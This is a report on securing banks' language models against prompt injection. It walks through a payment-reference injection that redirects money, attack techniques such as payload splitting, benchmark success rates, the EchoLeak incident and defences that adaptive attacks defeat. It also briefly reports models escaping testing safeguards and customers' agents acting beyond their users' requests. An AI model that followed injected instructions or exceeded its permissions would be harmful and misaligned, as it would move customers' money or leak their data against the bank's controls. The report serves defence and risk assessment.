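# Securing generative AI in banks and lenders: prompt injection, training data and output monitoring

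## How banks use language models, and why security is a special problem

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Banks and lenders use it to answer customers' questions, pull figures out of documents, draft reports and, in fewer cases, carry out actions such as payments. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text. Many banks build on a supplier's model instead of training their own. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), based on a worldwide survey, found that 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside models. OpenAI was the most common supplier (76% of firms), followed by Google (57%) and Anthropic (35%).

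Securing a bank's language model means keeping outsiders from misusing it, and keeping it from disclosing customers' data or taking unauthorised actions. The text a language model processes can also act as instructions to it, a problem that older banking software mostly lacks.

### What a language model reads and produces

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model first learns to continue text of all kinds. Later training, on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, teaches it to respond to requests, so "list my last five payments" produces a list of payments rather than more sentences like it.

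The user's message is only part of the sequence the model processes. A bank's software usually puts the system prompt first, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only the bank's own products and never to give tax advice. The user's message follows. The software may then add relevant documents and the results of tools, such as a balance from the account database. Earlier messages in the conversation also stay in the sequence. A model "reads" a document only in the sense that the document's text is part of this sequence.

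The operator's instructions and all other text reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Suppliers place markers between the parts and train their models to give the operator's text priority, which makes the models more likely to behave as intended but does not guarantee it. Large language models "do not reliably separate instructions from data", according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), so security teams have to treat even support tickets, system logs and pasted text as untrusted. Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which uses text to make the model break its operator's instructions.

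Language models are useful to banks because they respond to instructions in ordinary language. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the example of an analyst who wants a chart of the bank's largest counterparty exposures, meaning the sums it could lose if its trading partners failed to pay. The analyst once needed one programming language to fetch the data and another to draw the chart, but can now type the request in a sentence. However, the model may also respond to instructions written in the documents it reads.

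Banks adapt a supplier's model in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a bank's or supplier's own examples. With retrieval, when a user asks a question, software fetches relevant documents, such as the current mortgage terms, and adds them to the model's input without changing the model.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a payment or database function, and act on the results. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives the details of the call. Ordinary software then carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads for its next step. An agent may take many such steps between one user message and the next.

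### What banks use them for

Customer service is the use the public sees most. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of financial firms had AI-powered customer support at pilot stage or beyond (67% of established institutions and 82% of fintechs, the younger technology-based firms), though these figures may include older chatbots that follow a fixed script. The EBA (2025), which drafts common rules for banks in the European Union, found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that touch consumers. In August 2026, the British digital bank Starling added money-management tools to its conversational assistant and planned to add more each week (Faridi, 2026, *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management*).

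Many of the other uses involve paperwork. A model can take an income figure from a pay slip, compare a contract with a template, or draft a credit memo, a lender's internal document setting out the case for and against a loan. According to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking*, a review of how banks deploy AI, uses in commercial banking rose from 8 to 22 in one quarter, and what they had in common was document-heavy work. Its examples include agents that check customers' identities at BNP Paribas and end-to-end credit automation at Danske Bank.

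Staff assistants summarise and draft for employees. American Banker reported on two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of the auto lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, who built an assistant to summarise security alerts and gather the evidence behind them. They said that with this assistant, which could only read and draft, the average time to detect a threat fell by 36% and the time to respond by 22%. When an agent made decisions or acted on alerts, they said, it created new incidents.

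Agents that act are newer, and the most detailed figures on them come from the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, supervises how British financial firms treat their customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results. Of 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and 105 also answered detailed questions about agents:

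| What the 105 firms reported about agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents deployed for any purpose | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents for automated customer communications | 16% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as starting payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The sample includes insurers and investment firms, so the share among banks alone could differ.

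Other surveys report much more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they can reflect different definitions. An agent that acts within predefined rules has some autonomy, so a survey that counts such agents will find far more autonomous agents than one that asks about broad autonomy. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) argues more generally that claims of AI adoption deserve scepticism while nobody has a clear definition.

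The trend toward generative AI is clearer. Foundation models, the broad class that includes large language models, made up 17% of AI uses in an earlier round of the British survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, though the categories and the respondents differ somewhat. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

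Customers will also use their own agents. Large American banks let these outside agents see customer accounts but not move money by themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

### Two running examples

The rest of this report uses two hypothetical systems to illustrate the risks and controls. The customer assistant is a bank's chatbot that answers questions and can view the customer's account and start payments. The loan-file reader is a language model that reads an applicant's documents and passes figures or a recommendation to the credit decision.

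| | Customer assistant | Loan-file reader |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | System prompt, customer's messages, help pages, transaction records | System prompt, application form, pay slips, bank statements, tax returns, the lender's credit policy |
| What it can reach | The customer's account data and a payment function | The loan file and the system that makes or supports the credit decision |
| What it produces | Replies, and requests to start payments | Income and debt figures, a recommendation, a draft credit memo |
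| Who relies on the result | The customer, the payment system, complaints staff | The underwriter (who decides on the loan), the credit model, the applicant |

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to check whether the rent has gone out and, if it has, to send $200 to a sister. The bank's software joins the system prompt and the customer's message into one sequence. The model writes a request for recent transactions, and the software runs it and returns the list as more text. That list contains words the customer did not write, because anyone who sends the customer a payment can usually fill in a reference line. The model then writes a payment request with an amount and a payee, which the payment system either carries out or rejects.

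The loan-file reader cannot move money, and an applicant may never know it exists, but almost everything it reads comes from someone who wants a particular answer. If it reports a monthly income of $9,000 when the pay slips show $6,000, the affordability calculation uses the wrong figure like any other, and the underwriter may see that figure without seeing the pay slips.

A system's technical sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much risk it poses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, says in its November 2026 framework for examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026).

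### What a bank already has in place

Several established functions already apply to both systems. US rules require a bank to have a written information security programme, through which it controls who can log in to what, encrypts records, fixes vulnerable software and watches for intruders. Model risk staff list the models the bank relies on and arrange validation, an assessment of whether each model works as intended and what its limits are. Compliance staff check that the bank obeys the law, including the rules on lending, privacy and statements to customers. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's controls work.

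Banks usually arrange these functions in three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that run a product and own its risks. For the customer assistant, these are the retail banking unit and the engineers who build for it. The second line, risk management and compliance, sets limits and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, is independent of both and reports to the board. Model risk staff normally belong to the second line, while information security often spans the first two.

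Each function can do its usual job well and still miss a command inside a document. Suppose an applicant uploads a bank statement that includes an instruction, in tiny pale text, for any AI system to report a higher income. The security programme's virus scanner finds nothing because the file contains no malicious code. The applicant used the proper upload page, and the loan-file reader had permission to open the file.

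Validation may not catch it either, if the validators measured accuracy on a sample of honest statements. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes the kind of credit model that older practice assumed. Such a model takes defined inputs, applies a documented method and produces an estimate, so validators can understand its behaviour before launch. Free text has no such defined set of inputs. The US agencies' 2026 model risk guidance, SR 26-2, also excludes generative and agentic AI, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes.

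Compliance staff would review the lending criteria and the letters to applicants and find both in order, because the false figure entered before anyone applied the criteria. Auditors might sample the file months later and compare it with the bank's written rules. If no rule mentions hidden text, they have no standard to hold first-line staff to.

Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 24% of respondents to the British survey reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they use, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. For the third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but the bank can't learn from it how the model will respond to malicious instructions in a pay slip.

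Supervisors also see AI risk as spanning many areas of a bank. ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks, regards AI as affecting operational, conduct, compliance and strategic risk as well as model risk in the narrow sense. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and its framework describes what AI changes in sixteen areas, including model risk, privacy, cybersecurity and internal audit. This approach leaves each area to the people who already have expertise in it, but someone has to coordinate their work.

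### What a security policy is

A security policy for these systems states in writing what each system may read and do, which safeguards must be in place, how the bank tests them and who is responsible for each.

For the customer assistant, one entry might permit payments only to payees the customer has already saved. The payment system should enforce this limit by rejecting any other payee, whatever text the model produces. Testers would try to make the assistant pay a stranger, and the head of retail payments would be responsible for the result. Security engineers could build the limit from the entry, and auditors could check that it is followed.

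In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that American examiners have begun to ask whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, and whether the bank can shut it down. To answer these questions, a bank needs to have written down and tested those limits, and to have given a particular person the authority and means to switch the system off.

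## Who can attack a bank's language model, and how prompt injection works

A bank needs to know who might try to get past the limits on a language model before it can decide what those limits should be. Security engineers record this in a threat model, which covers what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they could reach it and what harm a successful attack would do. For the customer assistant, the main things to protect are money, customer data, the promises made on the bank's behalf and the system prompt.

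### What is worth protecting

The assistant can start payments, so an attacker who controls what it writes may be able to move a customer's money. The customer or the bank bears the loss. The bank also pays staff to trace the money and handle the complaint, and it may have to switch the assistant off while engineers fix it.

The assistant can read balances, saved payees and transactions, which can reveal where a customer works, lives and gets medical treatment. A fraudster who knows a customer's last three purchases can convincingly pose as the bank over the phone. If data leaks, privacy law may also require the bank to notify customers and regulators.

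A chatbot's statements to customers can also cost a company money, because a court may hold the company to them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A customer who tricks an assistant into promising a refund has a weaker claim than that passenger, who had asked an honest question, but the bank may have to prove the trick.

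The system prompt itself is less valuable to an attacker. It reveals which rules the operator has set, and so where to look for gaps. A leak does more damage if engineers have put a secret in the prompt, such as a password or the largest refund the assistant may offer.

### Who might attack

Customers are the largest group of possible attackers. A customer who wants a late fee refunded is already logged in, needs no technical skill and can reword the request as many times as the bank allows. Each success may cost the bank only a few dollars, but a wording that works can spread online within hours.

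Fraudsters want transfers or data, usually from other people's accounts. They can write text where the assistant will later read it, and they have their own AI. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly worked together. The agents breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them.

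Insiders can attack the model more easily. An employee who edits the bank's help pages can put text into thousands of customers' conversations, and one who edits the system prompt can affect every conversation. Most financial firms use another company's model, so an intruder at that supplier may reach many banks at once.

The industry's own list of threats is broader. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) comes from a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. It sets out fifteen threats, twelve of which it classes as new or particular to generative AI. Those that bear most directly on the customer assistant are:

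- prompt injection
- excessive agency, meaning that the bank has given the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have
- compromise of a model supplier, which can expose stored prompts, training data and the databases used for retrieval
- insiders who leak confidential information to outside models
- poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from
- data extraction and denial of service, both of which FS-ISAC treats as existing cyber threats

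The taxonomy also includes bias and hallucination, the confident statement of false information, neither of which needs an attacker.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by exceeding its instructions. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks set up internal teams to examine their systems after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards. The models had gained access to systems at several organisations, including the AI startup Hugging Face. One source told Reuters that the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Although this was not prompt injection, an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do in either case.

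Where a firm is exposed depends on its size, according to *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Small firms typically buy a finished product and depend on the supplier's security. Midsize firms connect AI to sensitive data in several business units. Large firms connect it to customer databases and trading systems, so an attack on a large firm could expose far more records.

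### Where text enters

An attacker needs a way to put text into the sequence the model reads. The customer assistant offers several:

| Entry point | Who can write there | What an attacker might want |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer, or someone with a stolen login | A refund, a promise, the system prompt |
| Bill or letter pasted into the chat | Whoever wrote the document | A payment to a different account |
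| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the customer money | A transfer, or account data |
| Help pages | Bank staff, content suppliers, an intruder | False statements to many customers |
| System prompt | Bank engineers, a software supplier | Control of every conversation |

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to make the model break its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a document, message or web page that the model reads while doing its task. The customer is usually the victim of an indirect attack and may see nothing unusual. Applicants can also attack the loan-file reader by hiding instructions in the documents they submit.

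As FINRA points out, neither kind requires a break-in, because the model already has legitimate access to the firm's data and systems.

### Why the model follows the wrong instructions

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. The model continues that sequence using patterns it learned in training, where text that looked like a request was often followed by an attempt to carry it out. An injected request can therefore trigger the same pattern as a real one. The application then treats the output as an answer to the developer's instructions, even if the injected request led to it. Suppliers train their models to be more likely to follow the operator's text, and attackers look for wording that makes the model follow theirs instead.

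Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe this with a simple notation. Let *s* be the instruction for the intended task and *x* the data for it. The plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Normally the model receives

*s* + *x*

The attacker has a task of their own, with an instruction *s′* and data *x′*, and can change only the data that the application collects. They add their task to it, often after some linking text *z* that makes the first task look finished. The model then receives

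*s* + *x* + *z* + *s′* + *x′*

The attack succeeds if the output carries out the attacker's task. Suppose a customer asks whether the rent has gone out. Then *s* is the request to check, and *x* is the list of transactions. The attacker's *s′* is an instruction to make a payment, and *x′* is the account number and the amount. A careful attacker would want the model to do both tasks, because a customer who gets a correct answer about the rent has no reason to look further.

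Prompt injection is harder to prevent in a customer assistant because the assistant has two legitimate sources of instructions. The operator sets the rules in the system prompt, and the customer makes requests within those rules. An assistant that ignored every instruction outside the system prompt couldn't act on customers' requests.

When a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, it has to follow the bill's instructions on whom to pay, how much and by when. A fraudster who changes only the account number adds false data but no new instruction, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would pay the wrong person. This kind of invoice fraud is much older than AI, and human clerks fall for it too.

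### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. A carelessly written website might build a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor who types SQL can then change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database.

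That problem has a dependable solution, the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a gap, such as "find the payee whose name is ___". The database interprets the command before it puts the visitor's text in the gap, so it can only treat that text as a name to search for, even if the text is valid SQL.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because language models don't separate commands from data. A database handles the two differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. In a language model, markers and extra training can only imitate that boundary, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does.

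David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but on this view a language model stays confusable however carefully they build around it. If the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the customer assistant, that includes anything a stranger could do with its payment function. A bank that cannot accept that risk has to restrict the function or do without the model.

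A model that resists nearly every attack may still not be secure enough for a bank. Banks accept small error rates elsewhere, but an attacker chooses which errors occur, can repeat an attempt and can reuse whatever succeeds. A one-in-a-thousand failure is a nuisance in a system that summarises complaints, but in a payment system open to millions of people, somebody will find the failure and use it again.

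David C warns that if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, they could face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults made the attacks rare, but only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

### An attack through a payment reference

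An indirect attack on the customer assistant could begin with a payment of one cent.

1. A fraudster sends the customer a small sum and fills in the reference line with text addressed to an AI system, asking for a transfer to an account the fraudster controls. The fraudster needs the customer's account number but no password.
2. The payment system checks the amount and the account, finds both valid and stores the reference as a piece of text.
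3. Some days later, the customer opens the app and asks whether the rent has gone out.
4. The assistant fetches the recent transactions, and the fraudster's reference enters the text the model reads.
5. If the injection works, the model's next output is a payment request that names the fraudster's account.
6. The software passes the request to the payment system. The customer has logged in, the account has enough money and the request is in the right format, so the payment goes through.
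7. The assistant tells the customer that the rent has gone out.

Every component except the model has worked as designed. The transaction record shows a payment from a properly authenticated session, so an investigator would need the full text the model read, including the tool results, to find the cause.

Many payment systems make the attack harder by allowing only a short reference, such as 18 characters for a British Faster Payment or 140 for a standard euro transfer. A bill, however, has room for whole paragraphs of hidden text. The attack also fails at the sixth step, whether or not the model recognises it, if the payment system rejects payees the customer has not saved or if the customer has to approve the payment on a screen that the model does not control.

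FS-ISAC describes several variants of prompt injection. In stored prompt injection, an attacker who can alter the database a model retrieves documents from leaves an instruction there that can affect later conversations. If the software turns a model's output into database commands, the injected text can lead to a conventional SQL injection. In recursive injection, one model's output contains an instruction aimed at a second model. A bank where one agent summarises messages and another acts on the summaries would have to consider this, because the second agent may never read the original message.

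### How often attacks succeed in tests

The best-known early test of such attacks on agents is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives agents 97 ordinary tasks across a simulated workplace, travel service, Slack messaging account and bank. The researchers plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Pairing each ordinary task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

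The banking part pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals, which gives 144 test cases. In one task the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file. The planted text can appear in the bill or in the description of an incoming transaction, much as in the example above. The attacker may want the agent to send money, redirect the monthly rent payment or change the user's password. A program checks the state of the simulated bank afterwards, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent has done what the attacker wanted.

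Debenedetti and colleagues found that the models of the time completed fewer than 66% of ordinary tasks even when nobody attacked them, and that attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Those agents have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models that banks use in late 2026. The test's design remains more relevant because it measures usefulness and security together. A test of security alone would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request, including legitimate ones such as paying a bill.

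*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) examines direct attacks by customers. Its benchmark has 100 scripts in which a user tries to get something the rules do not allow, covering ten kinds of customer service, including a bank's chatbot. Zhang sent each script to five models and recorded only the first reply. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the attack. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

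Success rates varied widely by type of service. Attacks on airline support succeeded about 56% of the time, and those on a hotel front desk about 28%. The bank chatbot, a car dealer and a shopping hotline had rates of roughly 13% to 17%. Rates for health care portals and second-hand marketplaces were among the lowest, at 2% to 6%.

Results also varied between models. Zhang adjusted the rates for differences between the kinds of service and between the two judges:

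| Model | Adjusted attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so a bank cannot assume that upgrading its model will improve resistance to these attacks.

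The most effective technique was payload splitting, in which the user divides a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and gets the model to put them together. It succeeded 26% of the time after adjustment. Adding pressure or constraints at the end of a message succeeded 19% of the time, and role play and disguised wording each succeeded 12% of the time. The crudest messages, which include telling the model outright to ignore its instructions, had the lowest success rate, at 10%. A bank that tests its assistant only with such commands will underestimate the risk.

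These numbers have some limitations. The 100 scripts averaged ten per service, so the bank chatbot's rate is probably based on about fifty replies. The models had no tools, and an attack counted as a success if the reply agreed to an action, whether or not a real system would have carried it out. Two of the tested models also acted as judges, which could have biased the scoring, although both ranked the techniques in the same order.

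Testing only a single reply can understate the risk, because real customers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that firmly refuses one wording may refuse similar ones, but a persistent customer could still succeed more often than the single-attempt rate suggests.

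### Incidents in deployed assistants

Some attacks on real assistants have mostly caused embarrassment. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, and the chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe. No sale followed, but the conversation spread widely online.

A more serious case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email while answering an unrelated question, it could send internal data to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

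There is little public evidence of banks losing money to prompt injection. David C writes that prompt injection is regularly reported in systems that use generative AI, but gives no example of a bank that lost money. FINRA gives none either, and press reports from late 2026 on AI agents in bank accounts describe access and attempted actions rather than thefts through injection. The lack of reported losses is weak evidence of safety, because banks have little reason to publicise such a loss and an investigator who has only the transaction record may classify it as ordinary payment fraud. It is also possible that few attacks have led to theft, because only a small share of banks' agents can start payments.

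### Customers' own agents

Some language models that can reach a bank account do not belong to the bank. A customer may give a personal agent their online banking username and password and ask it to pay bills or find a better savings rate. The agent may also read the customer's email and browse the web, and an injected instruction in either place could lead it to make a payment from the customer's account. The bank does not control the model or see the email, and the agent logs in with the correct password.

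Mills reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that major American banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. In most cases, customers had willingly shared their login details, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to take actions their users had not asked for. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and one executive found it hard to distinguish an authorised agent from a rogue one.

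Mills relied mainly on unnamed sources and reported no losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said he received a daily count of blocked agents and that it was "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). There is therefore good evidence that outside agents have logged in to accounts, but much less evidence that they have done harm.

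Banks nevertheless acted quickly. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, as Hong reports. Citi does not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. Most banks have accepted read-only access or are moving towards it, as they did earlier for budgeting apps. Read-only access stops an agent from sending money, but an injected instruction can still make it leak the data it can see.

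Liability for payments made by customers' AI agents is unsettled. US law limits what customers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. But a person in the industry told Dunya News that if a customer has shared a password with an agent, the bank cannot treat the agent's payments as unauthorised. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that new Wells Fargo terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, make customers responsible for what their agents do, including the agents' mistakes. Who should pay when a third party has hijacked the agent is less clear, because the customer didn't ask for the payment. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

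Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, almost half their combined earnings. Wells Fargo's chief executive called the worry overblown, according to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news article. The security concern can still be real, but a bank that cites it should be able to say which attack a restriction prevents.

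Several companies are working on safer ways for AI models to access financial accounts. Schwab plans a controlled connection through which outside models could look up balances and research but not transfer money, 中财网 reports. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in August 2026. They can prepare trades, which the customer must approve, but cannot make payments or withdrawals. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can read account data through the financial technology company Plaid. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard for how an agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission, Hong reports. This would help a bank distinguish an agent from a person, but a correctly identified agent may still be acting on an instruction hidden in an email.

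## Controls against prompt injection

A bank can defend the customer assistant against prompt injection in four ways. Software can mark or clean untrusted text before the model reads it. The supplier can train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions. While the assistant is running, a detector can look for attacks, or the software can generate several answers and compare them. Engineers can design the surrounding system so that the model can do little harm. Cleaning, training and checking make an attack less likely to work, but only system design protects the customer once the model follows an injected instruction.

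Researchers usually report two figures for a control: the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes. Many tests use a fixed set of attacks that existed before the control did. Attackers who adapt to a specific defence have defeated many published ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) evaded one type of language-model detector, which caught as few as 1.5% of attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed set shows that a control stops copied or careless attacks, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the control would stop a determined fraudster.

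### Marking and cleaning untrusted text

The simplest controls change how the software presents untrusted text to the model. Spotlighting puts marks around the text and adds an instruction to ignore any commands inside them. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the text. A developer can add either in a few minutes, but the model still processes the injected instruction and may follow it.

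Cleaning removes injected instructions from untrusted text before the main model reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to do this. DataFilter receives the user's request and the untrusted text, then rewrites the text without the parts that look like an injection. Because the filter is separate from the main model, a bank can use it with a supplier's model that the bank cannot change.

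DataFilter needs the user's request because many harmless documents contain commands. An electricity bill, for example, includes an instruction to pay by a certain date, and a filter that deleted that instruction would make the assistant worse at paying bills. An early version of DataFilter that did not receive the request blocked every attack in AgentDojo, the simulated agent test described earlier, but also deleted many harmless commands.

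The researchers started from about 19,000 public examples, each with an instruction *s* and some data *x*. To simulate an attack, they took the instruction *s′* and data *x′* from another example and inserted them into the first. The filter then received

*s* and *x* + *s′* + *x′*

and learned to output only *x*. They placed the injection at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle, and included clean examples so that the filter would learn to leave those alone. Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then made up an ending for the text, so the researchers also cut some examples short to teach the filter to copy without completing.

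DataFilter and several alternatives were tested on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model. PromptArmor, one of the alternatives, uses a large general-purpose model to find the injection and then deletes it. Prompt Guard is a small detector. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attacker knew the system and adapted to each defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Highest attack success rate, fixed attacks | Attack success rate, adapted attacks |
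|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Sandwich prompting | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| Spotlighting | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter performed very well against fixed attacks and reduced usefulness by two percentage points. It added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to each task. It also outperformed the other defenses against adapted attacks, but all of them performed poorly. Some of the injections that got through looked like necessary steps in the user's task, which makes them hard for a filter to detect.

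Wang and colleagues call this all-knowing attacker an unrealistic but useful worst case. It is a little more realistic for a large bank, because anyone who can open an account can experiment with the bank's assistant for months.

DataFilter also works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers have to pick out the short request and pass only that to the filter. And it doesn't help when a fraudster has changed only the account number on a bill, because the bill contains nothing for it to remove.

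### Training the model to resist

Another control is to train the model itself to resist prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described training a model to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the operator's messages above the user's and the user's above tool results. SecAlign, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, and its 2025 successor, Meta SecAlign, use a related approach that focuses on instructions hidden in data.

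Meta SecAlign puts untrusted data in its own type of message, which gives the model a consistent sign of which text is data. The researchers insert an instruction into the data of a training example and pair two possible answers. The preferred answer carries out the user's task, and the rejected answer follows the inserted instruction. For an input *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, training increases the quantity

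[log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*b* | *x*)] − [log *p*₀(*a* | *x*) − log *p*₀(*b* | *x*)]

where *p* is the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ the probability under the original model. The first bracket measures how strongly the new model favours the preferred answer, and the second measures the same for the original. Training therefore rewards improvement over the original model, which helps to preserve what it could already do.

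This does not slow the model, and it can work well against known attacks. In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta SecAlign on six kinds of task, such as classifying news articles and answering questions about a passage. The best hand-written attack never succeeded, and the model's accuracy did not suffer. However, attacks optimised by computer against the model succeeded between 25% and 63% of the time, depending on the task. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

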